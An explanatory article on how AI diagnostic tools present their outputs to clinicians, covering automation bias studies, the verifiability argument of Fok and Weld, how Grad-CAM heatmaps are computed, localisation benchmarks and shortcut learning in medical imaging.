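# Presenting AI diagnostic outputs so that clinicians can check them

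## What an AI diagnostic tool shows, and what checking it involves

AI diagnostic tools are programs that take in medical images, recordings or patient records and return a finding, a diagnosis or an estimate of risk. Most of them work on images. *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (Pesapane, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,100 radiology devices, roughly three-quarters of all authorised medical AI. A clinician usually still makes the final diagnosis, and part of the job is to notice when the program is wrong.

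How well a clinician can check an AI tool's output depends partly on what the tool shows. Some tools show only a diagnosis, category or score. Others add material to inspect, such as an outline around a suspicious patch of lung or a few sentences of reasoning. Researchers have observed that this material can help clinicians catch the tool's errors, but it can also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

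### From the X-ray to the decision

Suppose a 64-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with a fever and a cough, and a radiographer takes a chest X-ray. A computer represents the image as a grid of brightness values. *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes how one commercial product, Lunit INSIGHT CXR, processes such a grid.

The software first rescales the brightness values to a standard range. It then passes them to a neural network, a program with a very large number of internal weights that are adjusted using labelled examples. This product was trained on about 85,000 chest X-rays from South Korean hospitals, some 12,400 of them with a nodule or mass. The network produces a coarse map of the image for each kind of abnormality it covers, and each cell holds an estimated probability that the abnormality is there. The highest value on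 the map becomes the score for the whole image, on a scale from 0 to 100. A threshold then determines whether the film counts as abnormal. Yoo and colleagues set it at 15, so a film that scores 16 counts as abnormal.

The clinician sees none of these steps, including the final threshold, which determines which findings appear on the screen. *Automated Detection and Ordinal Severity Grading of Periapical Lesions on Panoramic Radiographs* reports results for a 2026 dental detector at different thresholds. At 0.10, the program finds 93.5% of lesions around the tips of tooth roots and puts about 2.5 false marks on each X-ray. At 0.50, it finds only 63.4% of the lesions, but the false marks fall to about one in every five X-rays.

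Two measures describe this trade-off. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Researchers calculate both against a reference standard, the diagnosis they treat as true. Yoo and colleagues ran their tool on X-rays from 5,485 current and former smokers in a US screening trial, 34 of whom had a lung cancer visible as a nodule. It flagged 32 of the 34, a sensitivity of 94%, and cleared 83% of everyone else.

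The tool flagged 17% of the cancer-free participants, more than 900 people, and made 32 true detections, so only about 3% of the flagged films showed a malignant nodule. The data are old, but the same arithmetic applies to any tool that screens for something rare. A clinician who uses such a tool will see far more false alarms than true ones and has to tell them apart one at a time.

### One output, four displays

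Suppose the network gives the man with the cough a score of 82 for consolidation, and its map peaks in the lower right lung. Consolidation means that fluid or pus has replaced the air in part of the lung, as it does in pneumonia. A designer can show this result on the screen in several ways.

| Display | What the clinician sees | What the clinician can check on the film | What remains uncheckable |
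|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Consolidation present" | Whether a full reading of the film leads to the same answer | Which part of the film the answer rests on |
| Score | "Consolidation: 82" | The same, with a hint about how hard to look | Whether 82 means an 82% chance |
| Marked region | An outline around the lower right lung | Whether that area really is abnormally white, and whether something else could explain it | Whether the unmarked areas are normal |
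| Written reason | "Opacity at the right base hides the edge of the diaphragm; no fluid around the lung" | Each statement in turn | Whether the network used any of these features |

If a tool shows only its verdict, the clinician can check it only by doing the work again. Adding a score helps little, and the score is easily misread as the chance that the answer is right. That reading is sound only if the score has good *calibration*, meaning that it matches how often the answer is right. Of a hundred films that score 80 for consolidation, for example, about eighty should show it. Many scores are poorly calibrated. Pesapane warns residents that an output of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of malignancy. The dental detector's stated confidence differed from the observed rate of correct answers by about 32 percentage points on average, and its developers advise readers to treat it as a ranking.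 Read that way, the scores show only that a finding at 80 is more suspicious than one at 40.

The chest X-ray tools discussed here usually mark regions of the image. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a recent tool that detects and localises four categories of finding, including nodules and consolidation. The mark may be an outline or a heatmap, which is a coloured overlay, computed from the trained network, showing the areas that most influenced its output. In *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System*, Hong, Hwang and colleagues (2023) tested a version of the Lunit tool that offers an outline with a number beside it, a heatmap running from blue for low confidence to red for high, or both. They add that the tool's confidence does not properly reflect the probability of disease,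 which makes the blue areas too easy to ignore.

AI tools that draft written reports are moving towards clinical use. Aidoc (2026) announced in June that its software for drafting chest X-ray reports had received the FDA's breakthrough designation, which is meant to speed up access to new devices. The announcement listed automation bias among the known risks of such drafting. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) reported the same status for a second company's product in November. That product is still investigational. In a pilot study the draft cut reporting time by 49%, but this figure alone doesn't show how much of the saving came from quicker typing and how much from less careful reading.

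*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, suggests that these displays differ in how much effort they take to check. A clinician can check a flagged region at a glance, but checking a fluent diagnostic conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. Sánchez labels this a hypothesis, and it does not imply that a fuller display is always better. In *Impact of different artificial intelligence user interfaces* (Tang, Lai and colleagues, 2023), ten radiologists saw the same chest X-ray output in three forms. They performed better than they had unaided only when shown text alone, and not when a score, or a score and an overlay, was added. Eight of the ten preferred the version with text, score and overlay.

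### How clinicians go wrong with AI output

*Automation bias* means accepting an automated output without enough scrutiny. It leads to two kinds of mistake.

An error of action occurs when a clinician acts on a wrong output. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* gives an example in which readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans unremarkable when they read without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the scans had false AI marks. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 unremarkable in both cases.

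An error of omission is a finding that the clinician misses because the tool left it out. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers, who read mammograms first without AI and later with a commercial tool. On the cancers that the tool failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. False marks did less harm, and on cancer-free mammograms that carried one, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The sample was small and the researchers had included many AI errors (28 in 60 cases), so the size of the drop is a poor guide to daily screening. The contrast still suggests that omissions are harder to catch, because the reader has no mark to check.

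*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, even when reconsidering it. A physician who reads "consolidation" before looking at the image may attribute a shadow to pneumonia when heart failure would explain it better. Pesapane advises clinicians to interpret the image themselves before opening the AI output.

Clinicians can have good reason to change an assessment after seeing an AI's output. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 mammography study, residents gave reasons whenever they revised an assessment. Some changed the BI-RADS category because the AI drew their attention to a finding they had overlooked, which is what the tool is for. Others changed it because they trusted the AI over their own first judgement. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI, and they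 had become more confident without seeing anything new.

*Overreliance* is following the AI when it is wrong, as when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman because the tool suggested cancer. *Underreliance* is rejecting it when it is right. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, recounts a trial in Copenhagen in which software monitored emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. The software was faster and more sensitive than the dispatchers, but its alerts did not significantly increase the number of arrests they identified. It gave no reasons for its alerts, and Hildt thinks this may have made the dispatchers reluctant to follow them. Nobody has studied why they were reluctant, and the many false alerts could also explain it.

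Five radiology societies call the same tendency algorithmic aversion in their joint statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. It doesn't always lower overall accuracy. In the study by Hong and colleagues, trainees using the tool rejected many of its correct detections, and their sensitivity was 68% to 72%, compared with 84.6% for the tool alone. They also rejected many of its false detections, and their specificity was about 89%, compared with 70% for the tool. Their overall accuracy was about the same as the tool's.

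### The mammography experiment

Sánchez singles out the figures in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) as the clearest on how a bare verdict affects trained readers. The paper reports a reader study, an experiment in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases under controlled conditions. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard grading of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram was shown with a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

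Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience therefore made much more difference when the suggestion was wrong, though even the very experienced group then got fewer than half of the mammograms right. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than more experienced ones to follow suggestions that were too high, which in a clinic would lead to needless recalls and biopsies.

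There are good reasons not to apply these percentages to hospital practice. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, and no AI was involved. Three in ten of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than Sánchez would expect from a system in clinical use, and mistakes could not harm a patient. The experiment also had no arm without suggestions, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, as Diagnostic Imaging reported. The higher percentages therefore measure accuracy with correct advice, and nobody knows what these radiologists would have scored alone. If the inexperienced group would have scored 60% alone, the wrong suggestions lowered its accuracy by 40 percentage points, but if it would have scored 30%, most of the gap between its scores with correct and wrong advice came from the benefit of correct advice.

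The experiment establishes that a category on a screen can override a radiologist's own reading, at every level of experience. It did not compare that category with any other display. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that the team next wanted to look for ways of presenting AI output that encourage critical engagement.

### The verification argument

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld propose a test for any such presentation in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that an explanation improves a joint decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer, and that verifying must take little effort compared with solving the case from scratch. They measure success by complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone.

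In their main illustration, an AI answers yes or no to whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Given only the answer, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws its path, the person can trace it, accept it if it crosses no walls, and work only on the mazes where it does. The person and the AI can then do better together than either would alone, even if the AI is the weaker of the two.

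Most explanations don't help people check a model's answer, Fok and Weld say, because they describe how the model reached it. Highlighted words in a film review may show why a program judged the review positive, but not that the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. If the question is where Einstein was born, however, a reader can confirm the answer from a highlighted passage in a trusted source that names the town. Highlighting helps when the marked passage is enough to decide the question.

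Two points about the maze also apply to medicine. First, verification can be one-sided. A drawn path that hits a wall is wrong, but another path may exist. Similarly, a clinician who dismisses the shadow outlined on a chest X-ray has learned nothing about the rest of the lung. Second, a path to one exit is little help in deciding which of three exits is nearest, and Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see paths to all three. Much diagnosis involves the same kind of comparison, and evidence for pneumonia does not show that pneumonia is more likely than heart failure.

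It follows that an explanation's faithfulness, meaning whether it reports what actually determined the model's output, is secondary. For a single decision, Fok and Weld would rather have an unfaithful explanation that a person can check than a faithful one that nobody can. On this view, the sentence about the hidden diaphragm in the table above would be useful even if the network had never represented a diaphragm, because a clinician can look to see whether the diaphragm is hidden.

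Fok and Weld support this with a table of 29 comparisons from earlier experiments. The explanation allowed verification in five of them, and all five showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, only three showed complementary performance, and in those three people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. However, Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known. Only one of the 29 tasks, sepsis treatment, was clinical.

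The word "only" is the part of the argument most open to objection, because an explanation that could never confirm an answer can still discredit one. If a program diagnoses lung cancer and its heatmap highlights an artefact outside the lung, the radiologist has learned something important with almost no effort. Fok and Weld consider this case and reply that it seldom helps. Models often err for plausible reasons, with the heatmap on the lung. They are also sometimes right for bad reasons, and then the radiologist may reject a correct answer or at best has to start from scratch.

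That reply is fair for a single image. But a radiologist uses the same tool every day, and may learn from its misplaced marks that it makes mistakes around pacemakers or old scars, for example. Fok and Weld limit their claim to isolated decisions, and grant that faithful explanations may teach people about a model over time. This is a large concession, because clinical work rarely consists of isolated decisions.

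Published clinical results don't settle the dispute. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 53 dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of these, the researchers reported that aids such as heatmaps, similar cases or confidence scores made the output easier to interpret and diagnosis more accurate. In 22, some of them also among the 38, the format mattered, and some formats added mental effort or led to overreliance. The favourable results are weaker evidence against Fok and Weld than their number suggests, because if an AI is more accurate than its users, any display that makes them follow it more often will raise their average accuracy, whether or not they have checked anything.

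### Splitting the average

Separating those two effects takes a little arithmetic. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. Then

joint accuracy = *p* × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − *p*) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

where both accuracies in brackets are those of the clinician's final decision. Fok and Weld work an extreme case. An AI is right 10% of the time, and a person who is right 80% of the time alone can tell perfectly when to accept its answer. Together they score 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, so even a very poor adviser adds two points if its answers are easy to check.

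Average accuracy can hide large differences in how clinicians perform when the AI is wrong. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists scored almost 26 points higher than inexperienced ones on those cases. If the tool had been right 95% of the time, and both groups had responded to right and wrong suggestions just as they did, the very experienced group would have scored 80.5% overall and the inexperienced group 76.7%, a gap of less than four points.

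A hypothetical tool is right on 90% of chest X-rays. A hospital first tries it with only the diagnosis shown, then with a heatmap added.

| | Bare verdict | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' accuracy when the AI is right | 85% | 95% |
| Clinicians' accuracy when the AI is wrong | 60% | 30% |
| Joint accuracy (AI right on 90%) | 82.5% | 88.5% |
| AI errors that end as wrong diagnoses, per 1,000 films | 40 | 70 |

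Average accuracy is six points higher with the heatmap because clinicians agree with the AI more often, not because they check it better. Agreeing more often helps on the 900 films the AI reads correctly and does harm on the 100 it gets wrong, and at 88.5% the clinicians are still less accurate than the AI alone. A buyer who looked only at the average would probably choose the heatmap. The formula also counts every error equally, although a missed cancer is usually more harmful than an unnecessary scan.

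The heatmap's advantage also depends on *p*. The two displays tie when the AI's accuracy is 75%, and below that the heatmap lowers joint accuracy. If the hospital moved the tool to a clinic with older X-ray machines, where it was right on only 70% of films, joint accuracy would be 77.5% with the bare verdict and 75.5% with the heatmap.

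## Producing a marked region: boxes, outlines and heatmaps

The outline around the lower right lung of the man with the cough could come from a network trained on outlines drawn by radiologists. It could also come from a calculation run afterwards on a network trained only to tell which films show consolidation. The two outlines may look the same, but the clinician has different things to check in each case.

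### Three claims behind a mark

The *location* claim is that the abnormality is in the marked region. It is true if the man's lower right lung contains fluid or pus, regardless of how the network computed its score. A radiologist can check it by looking at the film.

The *reliance* claim is that the model's output depended on this area. It is true if the score of 82 came mainly from the lower right lung and not, for example, from a corner label that identifies a bedside film. A clinician cannot check this by looking at the lung, because the claim is about the model.

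The *intervention* claim is that changing this area would change the output. An engineer can test it by replacing the white patch with normal-looking lung and running the network again.

The regions a network relies on are usually the ones that change its score when altered, but not always. Suppose the man had pneumonia in both lungs and either patch was enough for a high score. The network would rely on both patches, yet erasing one would hardly change the score. Conversely, a black rectangle over healthy lung may change the score merely because no training image contained one.

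Detectors and outlining networks learn to mark the correct location. Heatmap methods such as Grad-CAM, explained below, estimate how much the model relied on each part of the image. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how the score changes. This tests the effect of changing the image, but only for the kind of covering the engineer chose.

### Networks that learn to draw

A detector learns from images on which experts have drawn boxes. For each training image, it predicts boxes, each with a label and a score, and the training procedure adjusts the weights whenever a box is misplaced, mislabelled or missing. A segmentation network, which produces outlines, instead labels every pixel. The most common design, the U-Net, shrinks the image in stages to take in context, then enlarges it, copying fine detail from the earlier stages to keep the borders sharp.

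Vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, can also write a box as four coordinates within a sentence. RadGrounder, the model in *Scalable Training of Spatially Grounded 2D Vision-Language Models for Radiology* (2026), does this and can instead draw outlines using an extra component. Its developers merge all boxes of the same kind on a slice into one. If a slice shows three enlarged lymph nodes, the clinician sees one large box and can't tell whether the model found all three.

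A box of this kind is itself a finding and does not explain any other output on the screen. If a product runs a detector alongside a separate classifier, the box can be correct even when the classifier's score is based on something else.

### A tissue map between the scan and the advice

One way to tie the drawing to the verdict is to make the verdict depend on the drawing. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, did this for optical coherence tomography, a three-dimensional scan of the retina made with near-infrared light. Their system, developed by DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, has two networks.

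The first network is a U-Net that turns the scan into a map of 15 classes, including healthy layers, diseased tissue and image artefacts. It learned from 877 scans, but experts outlined only about three of the 128 slices in each, which is about as much work as outlining 21 full scans. The second network receives only the map. It learned from the maps of 14,884 scans with known outcomes and suggests one of four referrals, from "urgent" to "observation only".

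On 997 new patients, the system made the wrong referral in 5.5% of cases, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best retina specialists working from the same scans. A single network that predicted the referral directly from the scan also had an error rate of 5.5%, so producing a readable map first did not measurably reduce accuracy.

A clinician can page through the slices, compare the map with the scan and see how thick each diseased layer is. If the map shows fluid where the scan shows none, the clinician has good reason to doubt the referral. The referral can't be based directly on anything the map leaves out, which is a stronger guarantee than a heatmap offers. But the clinician can't see how the second network weighs the tissues, and still has to judge the referral independently after finding the map correct.

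The map's value was clearest when the system failed. On 116 scans from another manufacturer's machine, the system got 46.6% of referrals wrong. The first network had labelled the unfamiliar texture as additional retinal layers, and its five separately trained copies produced very different maps. Anyone who knows the retina could have seen from the maps that something was wrong, but not from the referral alone. The team then had experts outline 527 slices from 152 of the new machine's scans and retrained only the first network, which cut the error rate to 3.4%.

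De Fauw and colleagues compared the system with experts who worked without it, so they did not test whether clinicians who have the map catch more wrong referrals. The design also requires a disease that appears as tissue with a distinct shape. De Fauw and colleagues note that one label per pixel may omit information needed for other diagnoses.

### How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap

Most developers have images with labels such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", but no outlines. Grad-CAM, a method introduced for photographs (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), produces a heatmap from a network trained on these labels, without retraining it.

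The calculation starts at the network's last convolutional layer. By this stage the network has reduced the image to a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each feature map records how strongly one learned pattern, perhaps a hazy texture, is present in each cell. Grad-CAM then takes four steps:

1. For every cell of every feature map, compute the gradient, which is how fast the score for the diagnosis would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly.
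2. Average the gradients over each feature map. The average is that map's weight.
3. In each cell, multiply every map's value by its weight and add up the results.
4. Replace negative totals with zero, stretch the grid to the size of the image and colour it.

In symbols, let *y* be the score before the network converts it to a probability, *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) the value of feature map *k* in cell (*i*, *j*), and *Z* the number of cells. Then

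*w*ₖ = (1/*Z*) × Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

heat(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ *w*ₖ × *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*))

In an invented example with two feature maps of four cells each, the gradients average 0.5 for map 1 and −0.2 for map 2.

| Cell | Map 1 value | Map 1 gradient | Map 2 value | Map 2 gradient | Weighted sum | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 0.1 | 3 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Upper right | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
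| Lower left | 1 | 1.8 | 2 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Lower right | 4 | 0.0 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Grad-CAM would color the lower right cell red, since 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. But the gradient of map 1 in that cell is zero, so slightly more of the pattern there would not raise the score. The score is sensitive to the lower left cell, which Grad-CAM leaves almost blank because it averages the gradients first. A later variant, HiResCAM, multiplies each value by its own gradient (*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, 2026). In this example, HiResCAM gives the lower left cell 1.4 and the lower right −0.2, so the hottest spot moves.

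The two methods agree in networks that end by averaging each feature map and adding up the averages, because the gradient is then the same in every cell. Several common chest X-ray networks have this form. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, point out that the map in these networks divides the score exactly among the cells. It therefore contains no independent evidence that the score is right.

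Heatmaps have vague borders because they are computed on a coarse grid. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had 14 × 14 cells. On a chest X-ray 42 cm wide, each cell would be 3 cm across, too large to show the outline of a 1 cm nodule. Stretching the grid over the image blends the colours between cells. The result looks detailed, but the interpolation and colour scale determine where the red area ends. To get a box from a heatmap, Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15% of the maximum value and drew a box around the largest connected area. On a film with two nodules, this method would leave out the smaller patch of heat.

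Removing the negative totals also means that a feature that lowered the score for pneumonia doesn't appear on the map, although a clinician deciding between pneumonia and heart failure would want to know about it.

Many newer models are vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and have no convolutional feature maps. Developers adapt Grad-CAM by treating the patches as a grid, or display the model's attention weights, which govern how much information passes between patches. Attention rollout is a common way to combine those weights across layers, but *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* describes it as lacking a theoretical justification.

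Developers who want to know exactly which parts of an image a network relied on can design the network to show this. In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) cut each chest X-ray into 64 square patches, had the network score each patch separately and averaged the scores. A map of the patch scores therefore shows exactly how much each patch contributed to the result. Across ten findings, the network distinguished X-rays with a finding from those without it about as well as an ordinary network of the same type (0.907 against 0.908, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). It did worse on pneumonia, and it cannot combine evidence from distant parts of the X-ray, such as a large heart with shadowing in both lungs.

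### Testing the location

The standard measure of overlap is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose an expert draws a 4 × 4 cm box around the consolidation, and the tool draws one of the same size 2 cm to the right. The boxes share 8 cm² and together cover 24 cm², so the IoU is 0.33. Many benchmarks require an IoU of at least 0.5, so this box would count as a miss, even though it would lead a radiologist to the right place.

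*Hit rate*, a more lenient measure, is the share of cases in which the hottest point of the map lies inside the expert's outline. The two measures can disagree sharply. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) includes a heatmap for fluid around the lung that scores an IoU of only 0.078 but still counts as a hit.

One study tested seven heatmap methods on ten chest X-ray findings against outlines drawn by two radiologists, and had a separate group of radiologists mark the same films for comparison. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but its hit rate was still 29% below the radiologists' on average, and 66% below for lung lesions. It did worst on findings that were small, numerous or irregular in shape. Heatmaps could also locate a finding poorly even when the network classified it well. The network was excellent at recognising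 tubes and other devices, but the hottest point lay on the device in only 36% of cases.

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) compared eight heatmap methods with networks trained on drawn regions. They scored every pixel as a prediction, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| | Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | Pneumonia |
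|---|---|---|
| Eight heatmap methods, worst to best | 0.024 to 0.224 | 0.160 to 0.519 |
| Average of all the experts' training regions | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained on drawn regions | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The most damaging result is in the middle row, which comes from a single fixed picture of where the disease usually lies, applied to every patient regardless of what the film shows. For pneumonia, this picture beat seven of the eight methods. A heatmap can therefore appear to find pneumonia simply because pneumonia tends to occur in the same places.

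Arun and colleagues also trained the same network twice from different random starting points and compared the heatmaps. For pneumothorax, their similarity ranged from 0.18 to 0.64, where 1 means identical. Two networks that draw outlines scored 0.98 on the same scale. A vendor that retrains its classifier may therefore change every heatmap a radiologist sees, even if the diagnoses stay the same.

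The choice of cases can also change which method scores better. Saporta and colleagues counted only films on which the finding was present and the network had detected it. When Wienholt and colleagues did the same, a Grad-CAM variant overlapped the experts' outlines better than their own patch scores did (0.238 to 0.168). When they added false alarms and misses, the patch scores overlapped better (0.069 to 0.054). A buyer who wants help with the AI's errors should ask for results that include false alarms and misses, though both methods scored very low on that measure.

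### Testing the reliance

A heatmap that reflects what a network has learned should change when that learning is removed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

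Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which gives crisp pixel-level pictures, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers scrambled. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. On a chest X-ray, such a program would trace the ribs, heart and diaphragm, and a reader could easily mistake the result for anatomical reasoning.

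The test is not conclusive. When Arun and colleagues scrambled the weights of chest X-ray networks, Guided Backpropagation passed, but XRAI, the method that localised best, failed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task and the images, and that Guided Backpropagation passes when the network has to pick out one object among several. Failing the test is a reason to suspect a map, but passing it shows only that the map depends in some way on the network.

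A deletion test checks whether removing the pixels that a heatmap marks as important lowers the model's score. The evaluator removes the hottest pixels first, then cooler ones, and records how quickly the score falls. If the map ranks the pixels well, the score should fall early. An insertion test starts with an empty or blurred image and restores the hottest pixels first, so the score should rise early. The results depend on what replaces the missing pixels, and a half-erased scan is unlike anything in the training data.

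In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) applied these tests to networks that sort brain tumours on MRI into three types. They trained one network normally and another with the extra goal of making its heatmap move with the image when the image is flipped or cropped. The extra goal raised the hit rate from 27% to 36%. It improved the insertion score from 0.73 to 0.78, worsened the deletion score from 0.36 to 0.41 (lower is better) and left a third removal test unchanged at 0.57. The heatmap highlighted the tumour more often, but there was no consistent evidence that the network relied on the tumour more. The experiment covers only one dataset and one type of network, but it shows that a vendor's localisation figures can't replace a test of reliance.

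### How well current models localise

Heatmaps locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. Chapagai and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on an older type of network and on a vision transformer, using films from Stanford, Hanoi and the US hospital that supplied the training data for both models. On the Stanford films, the hit rate was 58% for the older network and 38% for the transformer, compared with 89% for radiologists. The older network's accuracy varied widely, with its heatmap peaking in the right place for 96% of enlarged hearts at the training hospital but 5% of thickened pleura in Hanoi. Grad-CAM's hit rate was similarly low in mammography, at 41% in the benchmark that *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* cites.

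They then tested whether heatmaps can help identify errors. For each finding that the network flagged, they measured how concentrated the heat was, then compared correct flags with wrong ones. At the training hospital and at Stanford, the older network's heatmaps separated the two no better than chance. In Hanoi they did somewhat better. The margin by which the score exceeded the threshold separated them better at all three sites. In Hanoi, 57% of the network's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the largest margins cut that to 42%, compared with 50% for the half with the most concentrated heat.

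This bears on the question of whether a radiologist could catch errors by noticing heat in an absurd place, which the dispute over Fok and Weld's argument left open. Roughly half to two-thirds of the older network's flags were wrong, yet fewer than 3% had less heat on the chest than an even spread would put there. By this measure, misplaced heat would rarely have warned a radiologist of an error. The measure is crude because it considers only whether the heat is on the chest. A radiologist would also compare the hot spot with the shadow beneath it, and may do better.

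General-purpose vision-language models draw poor boxes. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) tested several on 418 medical images. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest average IoU, 0.24, and only 18% of its boxes reached an IoU of 0.5. MedGemma-4B, a medical model, averaged 0.05, less than the 0.10 that a fixed box in the centre of every image would have scored. Stronger general-purpose models have come out since, and their boxes need testing.

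Training on drawn regions improves localisation a great deal, but unevenly. *MedMO* (2026) reports that a model trained this way achieved an average IoU of 40.5% on lesions in the DeepLesion collection, where three other vision-language models scored zero, but only 15.9% on chest X-rays. Among models that match images with report text, *XBench* (2025) found that those comparing whole images with whole sentences localised poorly, with hit rates of 7% and 9% for two of them. Models that link words to parts of the image did better.

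Specialised detectors still far outperform general-purpose models on images like those they were trained on, but can fail almost completely on others. *LocAnyMed* (2026) tested four of them, counting a box as correct if its IoU was at least 0.5. They scored 79 to 83 out of 100 on images from the same collections as their training data, and below 2 on images from other collections. GPT-5.5 scored about 30 on the first set and 29 on the second. Detectors of this type can output only the categories they learned, which may account for part of the drop, but the result is still a serious warning for hospitals whose images differ from the vendor's.

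### Shortcuts

*Shortcut learning* occurs when a network uses a feature that accompanies a disease in the training data but is not part of the disease itself. Wienholt and colleagues cite two well-known cases: a pneumonia network that sometimes relied on the small metal "L" and "R" markers that radiographers place beside the patient, and COVID-19 networks that used such markers or the edges of the film.

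They also show how a localisation test can favour the wrong heatmap method. In their hypothetical set of films, every fracture comes with an "R" and every intact bone with an "L", and the network uses only the letter. One heatmap method correctly highlights the letter. Another highlights bones at random, but gets the better hit rate because it occasionally lands on a fracture.

Some shortcuts lie inside the organ, where they are harder to notice than letters in the corner. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a tube into the chest, so training images labelled as pneumothorax often show a tube. Wienholt and colleagues' network wrongly labelled one film as pneumothorax, and all four heatmap methods highlighted a chest tube. A hurried reader would see heat about where a pneumothorax might be. A network that has learned to find tubes will also tend to miss pneumothorax patients who don't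 have one yet, and they are the ones who need the alert.

A heatmap that highlights the correct organ is therefore weak evidence of sound reasoning. It shows which pixels influenced the network's output, but not how the network used them. A heatmap may highlight the heart whether the network is measuring the heart's width or recognising pacemakers. Some shortcuts have no specific location. If one hospital treats sicker patients and its scanner gives every image slightly higher contrast, a network that uses contrast as a clue to illness will produce a heatmap with heat spread across the whole image.

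The brain tumour data contain a subtler shortcut. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work in which tumour type could be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour, partly because of how the dataset's creators chose the slices. Their networks identified pituitary tumours with over 94% accuracy, but the heatmap's hottest point lay inside the tumour less than 13% of the time. They do not conclude that the networks relied on this shortcut, because the heatmap itself may be wrong.

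A vision-language model may not need the image to answer correctly. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only model answered 84% of 80 questions correctly, while three human readers scored between 59% and 81%. If the wording of a question can reveal the answer, a box shown beside a correct answer doesn't prove that the model based its answer on the marked region.

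### Choosing a mark

| Situation | Suitable mark | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician has to find, measure or biopsy a lesion | Box or outline from a network trained on drawn regions | Expert drawing time, repeated when the equipment changes |
| Several kinds of tissue together determine the advice | Tissue map that feeds a separate decision network | Works only if the map can hold everything the decision needs |
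| Only image-level labels exist, and the evidence is local | Scores for separate patches | Cannot combine distant parts of the image |
| Developers are looking for shortcuts before release | Heatmap, checked with deletion tests | Locates a suspicious feature without identifying it |
| The output has no location, such as a five-year risk of disease | None | A mark would suggest a finding that nobody has confirmed |

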